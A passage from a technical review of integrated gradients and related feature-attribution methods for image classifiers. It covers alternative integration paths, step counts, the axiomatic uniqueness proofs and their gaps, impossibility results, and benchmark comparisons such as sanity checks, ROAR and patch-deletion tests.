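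1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their values in the photograph, find the 10% with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
3. Move those pixels towards their final values and leave the others where they are.
4. Add each moved pixel's gradient, multiplied by the distance it moved, to its attribution.
5. Compute the gradients again and repeat until the image matches the photograph.

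Pixels with large gradients change later along the path, in the hope that their gradients will have shrunk by then because more of the image is in place.

The same small function shows how this affects the scores. At the baseline (0, 1), the gradient of *x*₁*x*₂² is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, so *x*₂ moves first. Its gradient stays at 0 as it moves from 1 to 2 because *x*₁ is still 0, so its attribution is 0. Then *x*₁ moves from 0 to 1 with a gradient of 4, so its attribution is 4. On the straight line, the attributions are 7/3 for *x*₁ and 5/3 for *x*₂. Both pairs satisfy completeness. When features act jointly, Guided IG can give all the credit to whichever moves last, which seems a serious drawback if the aim is to divide credit fairly.

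On ImageNet, Guided IG raised agreement with human markings from 0.655 to 0.712 for an Inception network with a black baseline. On the retina photographs it scored 0.619, below both standard integrated gradients (0.833) and a simple edge detector (0.643). To fix this, Kapishnikov and colleagues divided the straight line into segments at "anchor" points and ran Guided IG within each segment, which keeps the path closer to the line. With 20 anchor points, the retina score rose to 0.863 and the ImageNet score fell slightly, to 0.696.

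They also tested closed loops, which start at a photograph, pass through two random points and return. Every loop has a reverse loop with opposite attributions, so they take the correct average score for each pixel to be zero. For the Inception network, the squared error with Guided IG was about a quarter of the error with straight lines. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a method that avoids large gradients will tend to produce scores closer to zero whether or not it divides credit well.

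Guided IG is also slower because each step depends on the result of the one before. The images on a straight path are known in advance, so a computer can process them together. Guided IG can still process several photographs at once.

### Other paths

Researchers have proposed many other paths, and most keep completeness, because it holds for any reasonably smooth path between two fixed ends. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred version of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, so it needs no baseline colour. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) is designed to keep the intermediate images realistic. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and generates images from them, and follows the shortest path on the curved surface of images the network can generate. But it also trains the classifier on the autoencoder's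 reconstructions, so the method doesn't directly explain an existing classifier.

Spectral IG adds coarse structure before fine detail. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a grid of numbers and use singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns. The path adds the strongest patterns first, with some overlap. In photographs, the strongest patterns tend to be large shapes, while the weakest are mostly texture and noise.

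They compared the paths on three datasets and three convolutional networks, mostly with 200 steps. Their main score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Path | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
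| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG did better than the straight line in all nine combinations of dataset and network, though one difference was tiny, and took only about 16% longer. Manifold IG always scored close to the straight line, so realistic intermediate images made little difference by this measure. Guided IG did worse than the straight line in three of the nine combinations, all of them on photographs of pets or flowers.

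Kim and colleagues say that their mathematical argument for the path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions. It shows that the path retains as much of the picture as possible for a given number of patterns, but a network could still base its decision on a weak pattern. In a small trial on text, the method approached the performance of standard integrated gradients only with settings that made the two methods nearly identical.

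Geodesic IG uses the network to define distance, so a stretch of the path counts as longer if the output changes quickly along it. Salek and Enguehard look for the shortest path by this measure, but for images they can only approximate it, by bending a straight line away from large gradients. They tested the method on 100 photographs classified by a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and measured how much masking the top-ranked pixels lowered the predicted probability. Geodesic IG scored 0.27 on average, against 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for Guided IG. It took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about one second for integrated gradients.

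Salek and Enguehard justify the method partly with a new axiom, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in output. This would rule out the large scores that cancel each other on flat stretches, but it would also rule out legitimate negative scores. For *F* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, with the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), every path gives attributions of 3 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 4, but the output changes by only 2. This example contradicts Salek and Enguehard's theorem that shortest paths always satisfy the axiom. The claim that the axiom singles out the right path depends on that theorem, but the experimental results don't.

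*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) builds on Tan's idea of maximum uncertainty. The method starts at the photograph and adjusts it in small steps until the network gives every label about the same probability, while a smoothness penalty discourages speckled changes. This path produces its own baseline image, so the user doesn't have to choose one, but still has to tune the step sizes and the smoothing.

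On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597 on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. Blur IG scored 0.577 and standard integrated gradients 0.443. On the ordinary insertion test, Blur IG scored highest at 0.563, followed by FRInGe at 0.492 and integrated gradients at 0.415. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that their tests replace pixels with blurred ones, which may favour Blur IG.

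Other recent methods change what happens at each point of the path. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), each point is a whole distribution of images, and the method attributes the change in the network's average output as the distribution reveals more about the photograph. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several methods as different ways to divide each step's change in output among the pixels. One of them, IDGI, makes each pixel's share proportional to its squared gradient. Parts of the path where the output barely changes contribute almost nothing, which directly reduces the noise. But squares are never negative, so when the output rises, even a pixel that was pulling it down gets a positive score.

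Changing the path can clearly improve results on removal tests, and Spectral IG does so with little extra computation. It's less clear that the new maps are more faithful in general, because the ranking of the paths varies with the dataset and the test.

### How many steps are enough?

Captum uses 50 steps by default, but Kapishnikov et al. and Kim et al. used 200, and Sturmfels et al. used 500. The right number depends on how sharply the gradient varies along the path, so it can differ between photographs and between networks.

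The usual check is the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output. It has no universal threshold. Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for a gap within 5% of the change, but this target is unhelpful if the outputs at the baseline and the input are almost equal, because even a tiny error is then a large fraction of the change. In that case, one can compare the gap with the size of the output instead.

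The rule for combining the gradients also changes the result. With *F* = *x*₁*x*₂², a baseline of (0, 0) and four steps, taking the gradient at the end of each step gave a sum of 5.625 instead of 4. Taking it at the start gives 2.625. The trapezoidal rule, which Martino and Tschiatschek use, averages the two ends and gives 4.125. It needs only one more gradient in total, since neighbouring steps share an end.

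Expected gradients needs more samples for the same accuracy because it draws both the baseline and the position on the path at random. The error of a random average typically shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids this by drawing its baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the photograph. The average over these baselines equals a single integral that weights the gradient at each point on the line by the share of baselines that lie before that point. Evenly spaced steps can approximate this integral, and halving the error then takes only twice as many steps.

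If the baselines are spread evenly along the line, that weight is α, so the gradients closest to the photograph count most. However, Miglani and colleagues found that the later, flat part of the path was less informative than the earlier part. More accurate numerical integration doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

The completeness gap has the same limitation. In the example at the start of this section, exact integration gives a gap of zero for the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1), even though they rank the inputs in opposite orders. Guided IG's scores of 4 and 0 also have no gap. A small gap is evidence of an accurate approximation to the integral, not of a good choice of baseline or path.

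FRInGe shows that reducing one error can increase the other. When Martino and Tschiatschek limited how far the image could move in one step, the completeness gap typically shrank, but the path tended to end further from the state of maximum uncertainty intended as the baseline. The scores added up more accurately to the difference from the baseline, but the baseline itself was worse. They therefore report the two errors separately. With an ordinary baseline, the closest equivalent is to repeat the calculation with a second plausible baseline and check whether the same features score highest.

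## Do the axioms show that integrated gradients is the right method?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, which are properties they thought any attribution method should have. They claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method with all of these properties. If so, the axioms determine the path without any experiments, but they can't determine the baseline, which has to be chosen before they apply.

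### The axioms

There are six of them:

- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. The plain gradient breaks this rule for the function that rises to 1 and then stays flat.
- Implementation invariance: networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. It shouldn't matter whether a network computes 2*x* by doubling *x* or by adding two copies of it.
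- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores. If a pixel scores 4 in one network and 2 in another, it scores 3 in their average.
- Completeness: the scores sum to the change in output. For *x*₁*x*₂² at (1, 2), with a zero baseline, they sum to 4.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output scores zero. In a network that ignores blue, every blue value scores zero.
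- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have the same baseline and the same value, they get the same score. For *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, each gets 1/2.

Several older methods fail at least one of these axioms. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network one layer at a time, avoid the problem of zero gradients by using finite changes instead. However, the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of how a network computes its output, generally fails for finite changes. Both methods therefore break implementation invariance.

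Implementation invariance makes most sense for attributions to pixels. Hidden features are part of the implementation, so for them the axiom can only apply to the later layers.

### Path methods and their averages

Most of the axioms hold for any path, not only the straight line. Lerma and Lucas illustrate how the choice of path affects the scores with *F* = *x*₁*x*₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If we draw the path inside a unit square with *x*₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of *x*₁ is the area under the path and the score of *x*₂ is the area above it, so the scores always sum to 1. The straight line gives 1/2 to each. The curve *x*₂ = *x*₁² gives 1/3 to *x*₁ and 2/3 to *x*₂, and a path along the bottom edge and up the right side gives everything to *x*₂.

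Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that any way of sharing costs that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must be a path method or a weighted average of path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem from economics to neural networks.

The best-known average is the Shapley value. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, averaged over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. The Shapley value satisfies all six axioms, including symmetry, but its scores can differ from those of integrated gradients. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 1 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂, because *x*₁ is smaller all along the line. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that a preference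 for either answer is "somewhat subjective". They objected more firmly to the computation the Shapley value requires, since an image with 10,000 pixels needs 10,000 runs of the network for a single order.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a more lopsided example, *x*₁¹⁰⁰*x*₂ with both features rising from 0 to 2. The Shapley value splits the output equally, which they consider naive, while integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a share of 100/101. The equal split is defensible because setting either feature to zero removes the whole output. But raising *x*₁ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising *x*₂ by 1% increases it by only 1%. The two methods measure different kinds of importance, and the six axioms give no reason to prefer either.

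Friedman's theorem requires the path to be the same for every network. Guided IG's path depends on the network's gradients, so it can break linearity. With the baseline (0, 1) and the input (1, 2), Guided IG gives *x*₁*x*₂² scores of 4 and 0. The function 3*x*₂ gets 0 and 3, so by linearity the sum of the two functions should get 4 and 3. But adding 3*x*₂ makes the gradient for *x*₂ larger than the gradient for *x*₁ at the baseline, so Guided IG moves *x*₁ first, and the scores are 1 and 6. Someone who prefers Guided IG because of its results on photographs has to give up linearity.

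### The gap in the proof

Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to networks as it stands, because attributions can be negative and cost shares can't. Lundstrom and colleagues show what goes wrong. Suppose *F* = *x*₁*x*₂, the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 0), and the path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first segment. It rises to 1 on the second as *x*₁ increases, and falls back to 0 on the third as *x*₂ decreases. The scores are therefore 1 for *x*₁ and −1 for *x*₂, although the output and *x*₂ are both 0 at each end of the path. A method that uses such paths still satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

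To exclude it, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving any feature from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative score. With it they recover Friedman's result for smooth functions, that the only methods left are weighted averages of paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths spend almost no time exactly on a kink. The same axiom also repairs two other published uniqueness claims that had borrowed from economics in the same way, one of them in the paper that introduced Blur IG. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original axioms also admit methods that aren't averages of paths at all.

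The new axiom is easy to accept for pixels but less obvious for hidden neurons, whose activations can rise and then fall as the photograph steadily brightens.

### What singles out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas found that it isn't. Symmetry only applies to features with the same baseline and the same value, so a method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others without breaking the axiom. Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to use it in practice. The gap still matters for images, because symmetry also requires that swapping the two features leaves the output unchanged. This is almost never true of two pixels in an image classifier, so the axiom puts very little constraint on the scores for a photograph.

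Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is unique under four other sets of conditions:

| Methods considered | Extra conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single paths on which no feature turns back | Symmetry and scale invariance |
| Methods with linearity, completeness and non-decreasing positivity | Scale invariance and proportionality |
| Methods with linearity, completeness and dummy | Symmetric monotonicity |
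| Any method, for smooth functions | Fixed shares for products of powers, and continuity |

Scale invariance means that a change of units doesn't change the scores. If we convert a network to take a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit, the temperature should get the same score. This completes the symmetry argument, because we can rescale every feature so that its baseline is 0 and its value is 1. All the features then have the same baseline and value, so symmetry applies to every pair, and they have to move together along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from the baseline to the input.

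The condition suits the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If we double a latent and halve its dictionary vector, the reconstruction stays the same, so the latent's scale is arbitrary. The choice of scale does not affect integrated gradients or gradient times activation, but it can change a ranking by raw activation.

Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's score is proportional to its value, as when investors share a return that depends only on the total invested. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives proportional scores of 16 and 48, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this condition looks more sensible for money than for machine learning.

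Under symmetric monotonicity, if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, the first feature must score at least as much per unit of change. The rule also applies when the two features belong to different networks, and a feature that doesn't change must score zero. For ReLU networks, the proof needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of the rule that doesn't use derivatives.

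The last row of the table starts with products of powers, such as *x*₁¹⁰⁰*x*₂, and gives each feature a share proportional to its exponent. Sums of such products can approximate any smooth function, so a continuity condition determines the scores for all other smooth functions.

These proofs are sound, but each assumes at least one condition that a reasonable person could reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose. In cost sharing, economists have proved that no method has every desirable property.

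### Rotating a hidden layer

In 2024, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research offered a different argument for the straight line, aimed at hidden layers. A photograph is already divided into pixels, but a hidden layer's activations form a vector that we could describe with many sets of axes. *Interpretability*, the organisation's short post, proposes that attributions should behave sensibly when we rotate the axes.

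Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4) and a baseline of zero. If we choose new axes, one along the activation vector and one at right angles to it, the activations become (5, 0). The second direction is inactive, so the condition requires it to score zero and the first to get the whole score. The straight line meets this condition because it never leaves the first axis. A path that raises the first neuron to 3 and then the second to 4 passes through (3, 0), where the second new coordinate is −2.4, so the second direction could get a nonzero score even though it is inactive at both ends of the path.

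The post includes a sketch of a proof that only the straight line avoids this. By Friedman's theorem, the method must be an average of paths on which no neuron turns back. Let *s* be the distance travelled in the direction of the activation vector and *r* the distance from the straight line, and consider the test function

*F* = *s* × *e*^(−*r*²)

According to the sketch, every path except the straight line gives some inactive direction a positive score on this function. No path gives a negative score, so the scores can't cancel in the average.

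The sketch omits the calculation. Let *S* be the length of the activation vector. The output rises from 0 to *S*, and the active direction's attribution is ∫ *e*^(−*r*²) d*s*. By completeness, the attributions of the inactive directions sum to the rest, ∫ (1 − *e*^(−*r*²)) d*s*. Since no neuron's activation reverses direction, *s* only increases, so this integral is positive unless *r* is zero along the whole path, in which case the path is the straight line.

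The proof still has two gaps. Like Sundararajan and colleagues, Apollo Research applied Friedman's theorem to networks without assuming non-decreasing positivity, which the proof needs as an extra axiom. The wording of the condition is a bigger problem. In the rotated coordinates, the inactive direction starts and ends at zero, so it stays at zero on any path where no coordinate turns back. If we recompute the paths after rotating the axes, every method that averages over such paths satisfies the condition, including the Shapley value. The condition excludes the alternatives to integrated gradients only if it requires the path to stay the same when the axes change. That requirement is fair if the axes are arbitrary, and the proof works with it.

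Whether the axes are arbitrary depends on the layer. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. The axes of a sparse autoencoder's latents are also special, because the latents are trained to be sparse and rotating them would destroy that sparsity. The argument is strongest for layers without special axes.

The requirement also doesn't help with finding good axes. On a single image, it assigns the whole output to the direction of the activation vector, whatever that is. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers says that treating each such direction as a feature would be "clearly nonsense", and that we need many inputs to see which directions a network reuses. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) use many inputs to search for better axes. They chose integrated gradients because of the uniqueness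 argument, but they combine the scores from different inputs by squaring them, averaging and taking the square root. This stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

### Do the scores need to add up?

A commenter on the post from Apollo Research argued that we neither need nor want completeness. The commenter, who was "not very confident", doubted that any sensible method could achieve it and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, whether the baseline is zero or the mean.

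The author replied that completeness gives the scores a definite scale, and thought that without some such limit they would hardly count as attributions. The author was open to counterarguments and pointed out that the post's title calls integrated gradients only a "decent" method.

The reply isn't very persuasive when the goal is to rank features, because halving every score would break completeness without changing the ranking. Completeness can also conflict with accurate predictions of ablation, as it did for *x*₁*x*₂². It matters more for claims such as "this feature accounts for 30% of the class score", because the percentages then have to sum to 100.

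The doubt about the baseline is weaker, at least for pixels. In removal tests, the early part of the path, where the model's output rises, did better than the whole path, so ignoring everything far from the photograph would discard the most useful gradients. The gradient exactly at a black image may well be uninformative, though.

### Questions that the scores cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness and linearity can hinder a user who wants to use the attributions for one input to work out how the output would respond if one feature changed by a limited amount. The user has to choose between two possible answers, such as "it would rise" and "it would fall".

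Their theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value, and every rule for turning scores into an answer. For any such rule, the worst-case probability of being right when the first answer is true and the worst-case probability of being right when the second is true add up to at most 1, which a user could achieve by tossing a coin.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two functions:

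- *A*(*x*) = *x*
- *B*(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5, and 2 − *x* after that

*A* and *B* are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But a slightly larger *x* raises *A* and lowers *B*. We can fix any behaviour near the input and then bend the function further away until the score is whatever we like. Linearity extends this to many features, because in a sum of one-feature functions each feature's score depends only on its own function. The proof requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes under discussion, and that the class of possible networks include functions with such bends. ReLU networks of moderate size can have these bends.

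Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical questions. The first is recourse, which means deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as loan approval. A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output. The second is whether a model's output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect on the output.

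A worst-case theorem could be irrelevant to trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value were close to guessing on both questions in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), so the image results give no reason to prefer the plain gradient. Those results also concern small changes to single pixels, and few people use attribution maps to predict the effects of such changes.

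Some local questions do have reliable answers. For a linear model, all the usual methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. For a small enough change to any model with a gradient at the input, the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, one can run the model many times. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%. This check gives no false alarms and detects over 90% of real effects.

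The theorem doesn't support raw activation either. In the example, *x* is 1 for both functions, so its activation doesn't distinguish them any better than its attribution does.

The theorem also doesn't cover removing a feature, because setting a feature to its baseline takes it outside the range of changes that the proof allows. In the example, setting *x* to zero lowers both functions by 1, which matches the score, but this match isn't guaranteed when features interact. For a latent with a baseline of zero, removal is usually the change that researchers want to predict, and how well integrated gradients predicts it has to be tested experimentally.

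## How well does it find important pixels, compared with other methods?

Most comparisons of integrated gradients with other attribution methods score pixels. Besides the plain gradient, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the usual competitors are:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the gradients.
- Grad-CAM uses the channels of a late layer. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. For ResNet-50 this gives a 7 by 7 grid, which software then stretches over the image.
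- Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the score falls.

A good comparison also includes maps that don't depend on the network, such as random scores or the output of an edge detector. An attribution method should at least do better than these.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced Inception-v3's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a lot. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same maps for a random network as for a trained one.

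In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the ranking by signed score and the original one fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's change from the baseline. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, a black baseline, and a linear network with weights 2, 3, 2 and 3. The attributions are 0, 0.3, 1 and 3. With random weights of −3, 2, −3 and −2, they become 0, 0.2, −1.5 and −2. The signed order has almost reversed, but the order by absolute value is unchanged, because brightness varies much more than the size of the weights. A map of absolute values can therefore look convincing mainly because it resembles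 the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The signs in the integrated gradients maps changed, but the shape of a handwritten digit was still easy to see.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated these checks and found that all the methods it tried that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues against using the test to choose between methods. Uninformative noise can pass it easily. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the activations below them intact, and a highly active channel will probably still contribute strongly to the output through random weights. Even a correct map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original. The test is useful for rejecting methods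 like Guided Backprop, but a method that passes may still be inaccurate.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to deal with the unnatural images in deletion tests. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
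2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

One test removes the pixels that an attribution map ranks as most important, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. Retraining makes a large difference to accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%.

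When the top 90% of pixels ranked by integrated gradients (with a black baseline and 25 steps) were removed, a retrained network still reached 68.2% accuracy. Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more. Plain gradients (66.8%) and an edge detector (65.9%) also did worse than random removal. Integrated gradients did worse than random removal on photographs of birds and food too.

One variant of integrated gradients averages the squared scores from 15 noisy copies of each image. It did far better, reducing accuracy to 29.4%. Squaring the scores without using noisy copies gave only a small improvement.

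*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The paper suggests that smooth maps have an advantage, since its own method did better when its maps were smoothed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) confirmed this advantage in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test. On a set of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%, although neither choice uses any information about the network.

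This bias helps explain why Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients on ROAR, but not why integrated gradients loses to random pixels, which are at least as scattered. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) describes another problem that could explain that loss. If a map follows the object, the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the object's shape, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. Removing random pixels doesn't reveal the shape. ROAR therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients is worse than guessing at finding the pixels the original network used, but its results are a good reason not to trust the maps on appearance alone.

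### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed a test that avoids both unnatural images and informative masks. They divide each image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the logit drops. They add up the attribution in each patch and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the drops in the logit. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random attributions would score 0 on average.

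Before the test, they fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one random patch missing, so that it learns to handle such images. The position of the missing patch reveals nothing about the label, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%.

The table compares the results with those of three other tests. Higher scores are better in every column, but scores aren't comparable across columns. RISE covers the image with many random masks and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the class score was high.

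| Method | One patch, fine-tuned | One patch, original network | Cumulative deletion | Synthetic birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, uniform noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.479 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.545 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.517 |
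| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.576 |

In the fine-tuned test, integrated gradients with a noise baseline ranked first among 19 methods for explaining an ordinary ResNet-50, and with a zero baseline it ranked fifth. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM was clearly ahead. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, every method scored lower, and integrated gradients with a noise baseline tied for first with a form of LRP adapted to transformers.

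A correlation of 0.255 is still weak. BagNet, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.797 with its own built-in maps, so much higher scores are possible on this test. Someone who only wants to know which of 16 patches matters can delete each in turn, which takes 16 forward passes, fewer than integrated gradients needs with 50 steps. Integrated gradients becomes more useful when there are too many features to delete one by one.

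FunnyBirds is a dataset of synthetic birds with separate parts. Researchers can delete a part and measure how much the network relied on it, and the network has learned to handle birds with missing parts. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored highest of the 19 methods on this dataset, but its lead over RISE was small. It did worse with a noise baseline.

A good result on synthetic birds may not carry over to other known features. *Feature salience* (2026) compares integrated gradients, LRP and other methods with edge filters on images with and without watermarks. It concludes that the explanations are driven by a feature's visual salience rather than by how informative it is for the task.

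### Why cumulative deletion gives a different ranking

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranked second to last in the cumulative deletion test, but fifth when Hesse and colleagues deleted single patches from images given to the same kind of network. One reason is that the usual procedure computes the map only once, on the intact photograph, so when most of the image is gone, the map was computed for a very different input from the one the network is classifying.

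When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the maps after every deletion, gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients became the best methods. The sign of the scores seems to matter for small changes to the image, while their size matters more for large ones. Consistent with this, they also found that taking absolute values lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.196 to 0.111 in the single-patch test but raised it from 0.162 to 0.264 in the cumulative test.

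The ranking also changes with the value used to replace deleted pixels. Picard and colleagues found this in both ResNet-50 and vision transformers.

### The latest deletion tests

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on ImageNet photographs, pets and flowers. They used ResNet-50 and PVT-v2, a transformer that processes images at several scales. These are averages over the six combinations of dataset and network:

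| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.562 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.620 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| IG, average of 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

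The last column compares the map for the correct label with the map for a randomly chosen label. Guided Backprop scored 0.98 with ResNet-50, so its maps hardly depended on the label being explained.

Standard integrated gradients, with a black baseline and 100 steps, ranked twelfth on deletion and eleventh on insertion among the 13 variants that ran on both networks. Replacing the black baseline with a single image of random noise halved the deletion score without extra steps. Kavak and Wachinger propose averaging over 16 such baselines, which gave the best result on seven of their nine measures.

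Part of this gain may come from the test, which replaces deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images. For ImageNet, that colour is close to mid-grey, which is also the average of the noise baselines. The advantage of gradient times input over standard integrated gradients may partly have the same cause, because Kavak and Wachinger represent colours on a scale from −1 to 1, so multiplying by a pixel's value measures its distance from mid-grey rather than from black. However, the noise baselines also improved agreement with marked objects and sensitivity to the chosen label, which are both measured without replacing any pixels.

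The benchmark doesn't include SmoothGrad, LRP, occlusion or ordinary Grad-CAM. It gives good evidence against using a black baseline by default, but it can't show that the improved version is the best attribution method overall.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of its measures is the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a randomly chosen pixel lands in one 61% of the time.

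Swin-B is a transformer that computes attention within local windows, and EfficientViT-B2 uses a cheaper, linear form of attention.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
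| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| LRP for transformers | – | 0.83 | – | – |

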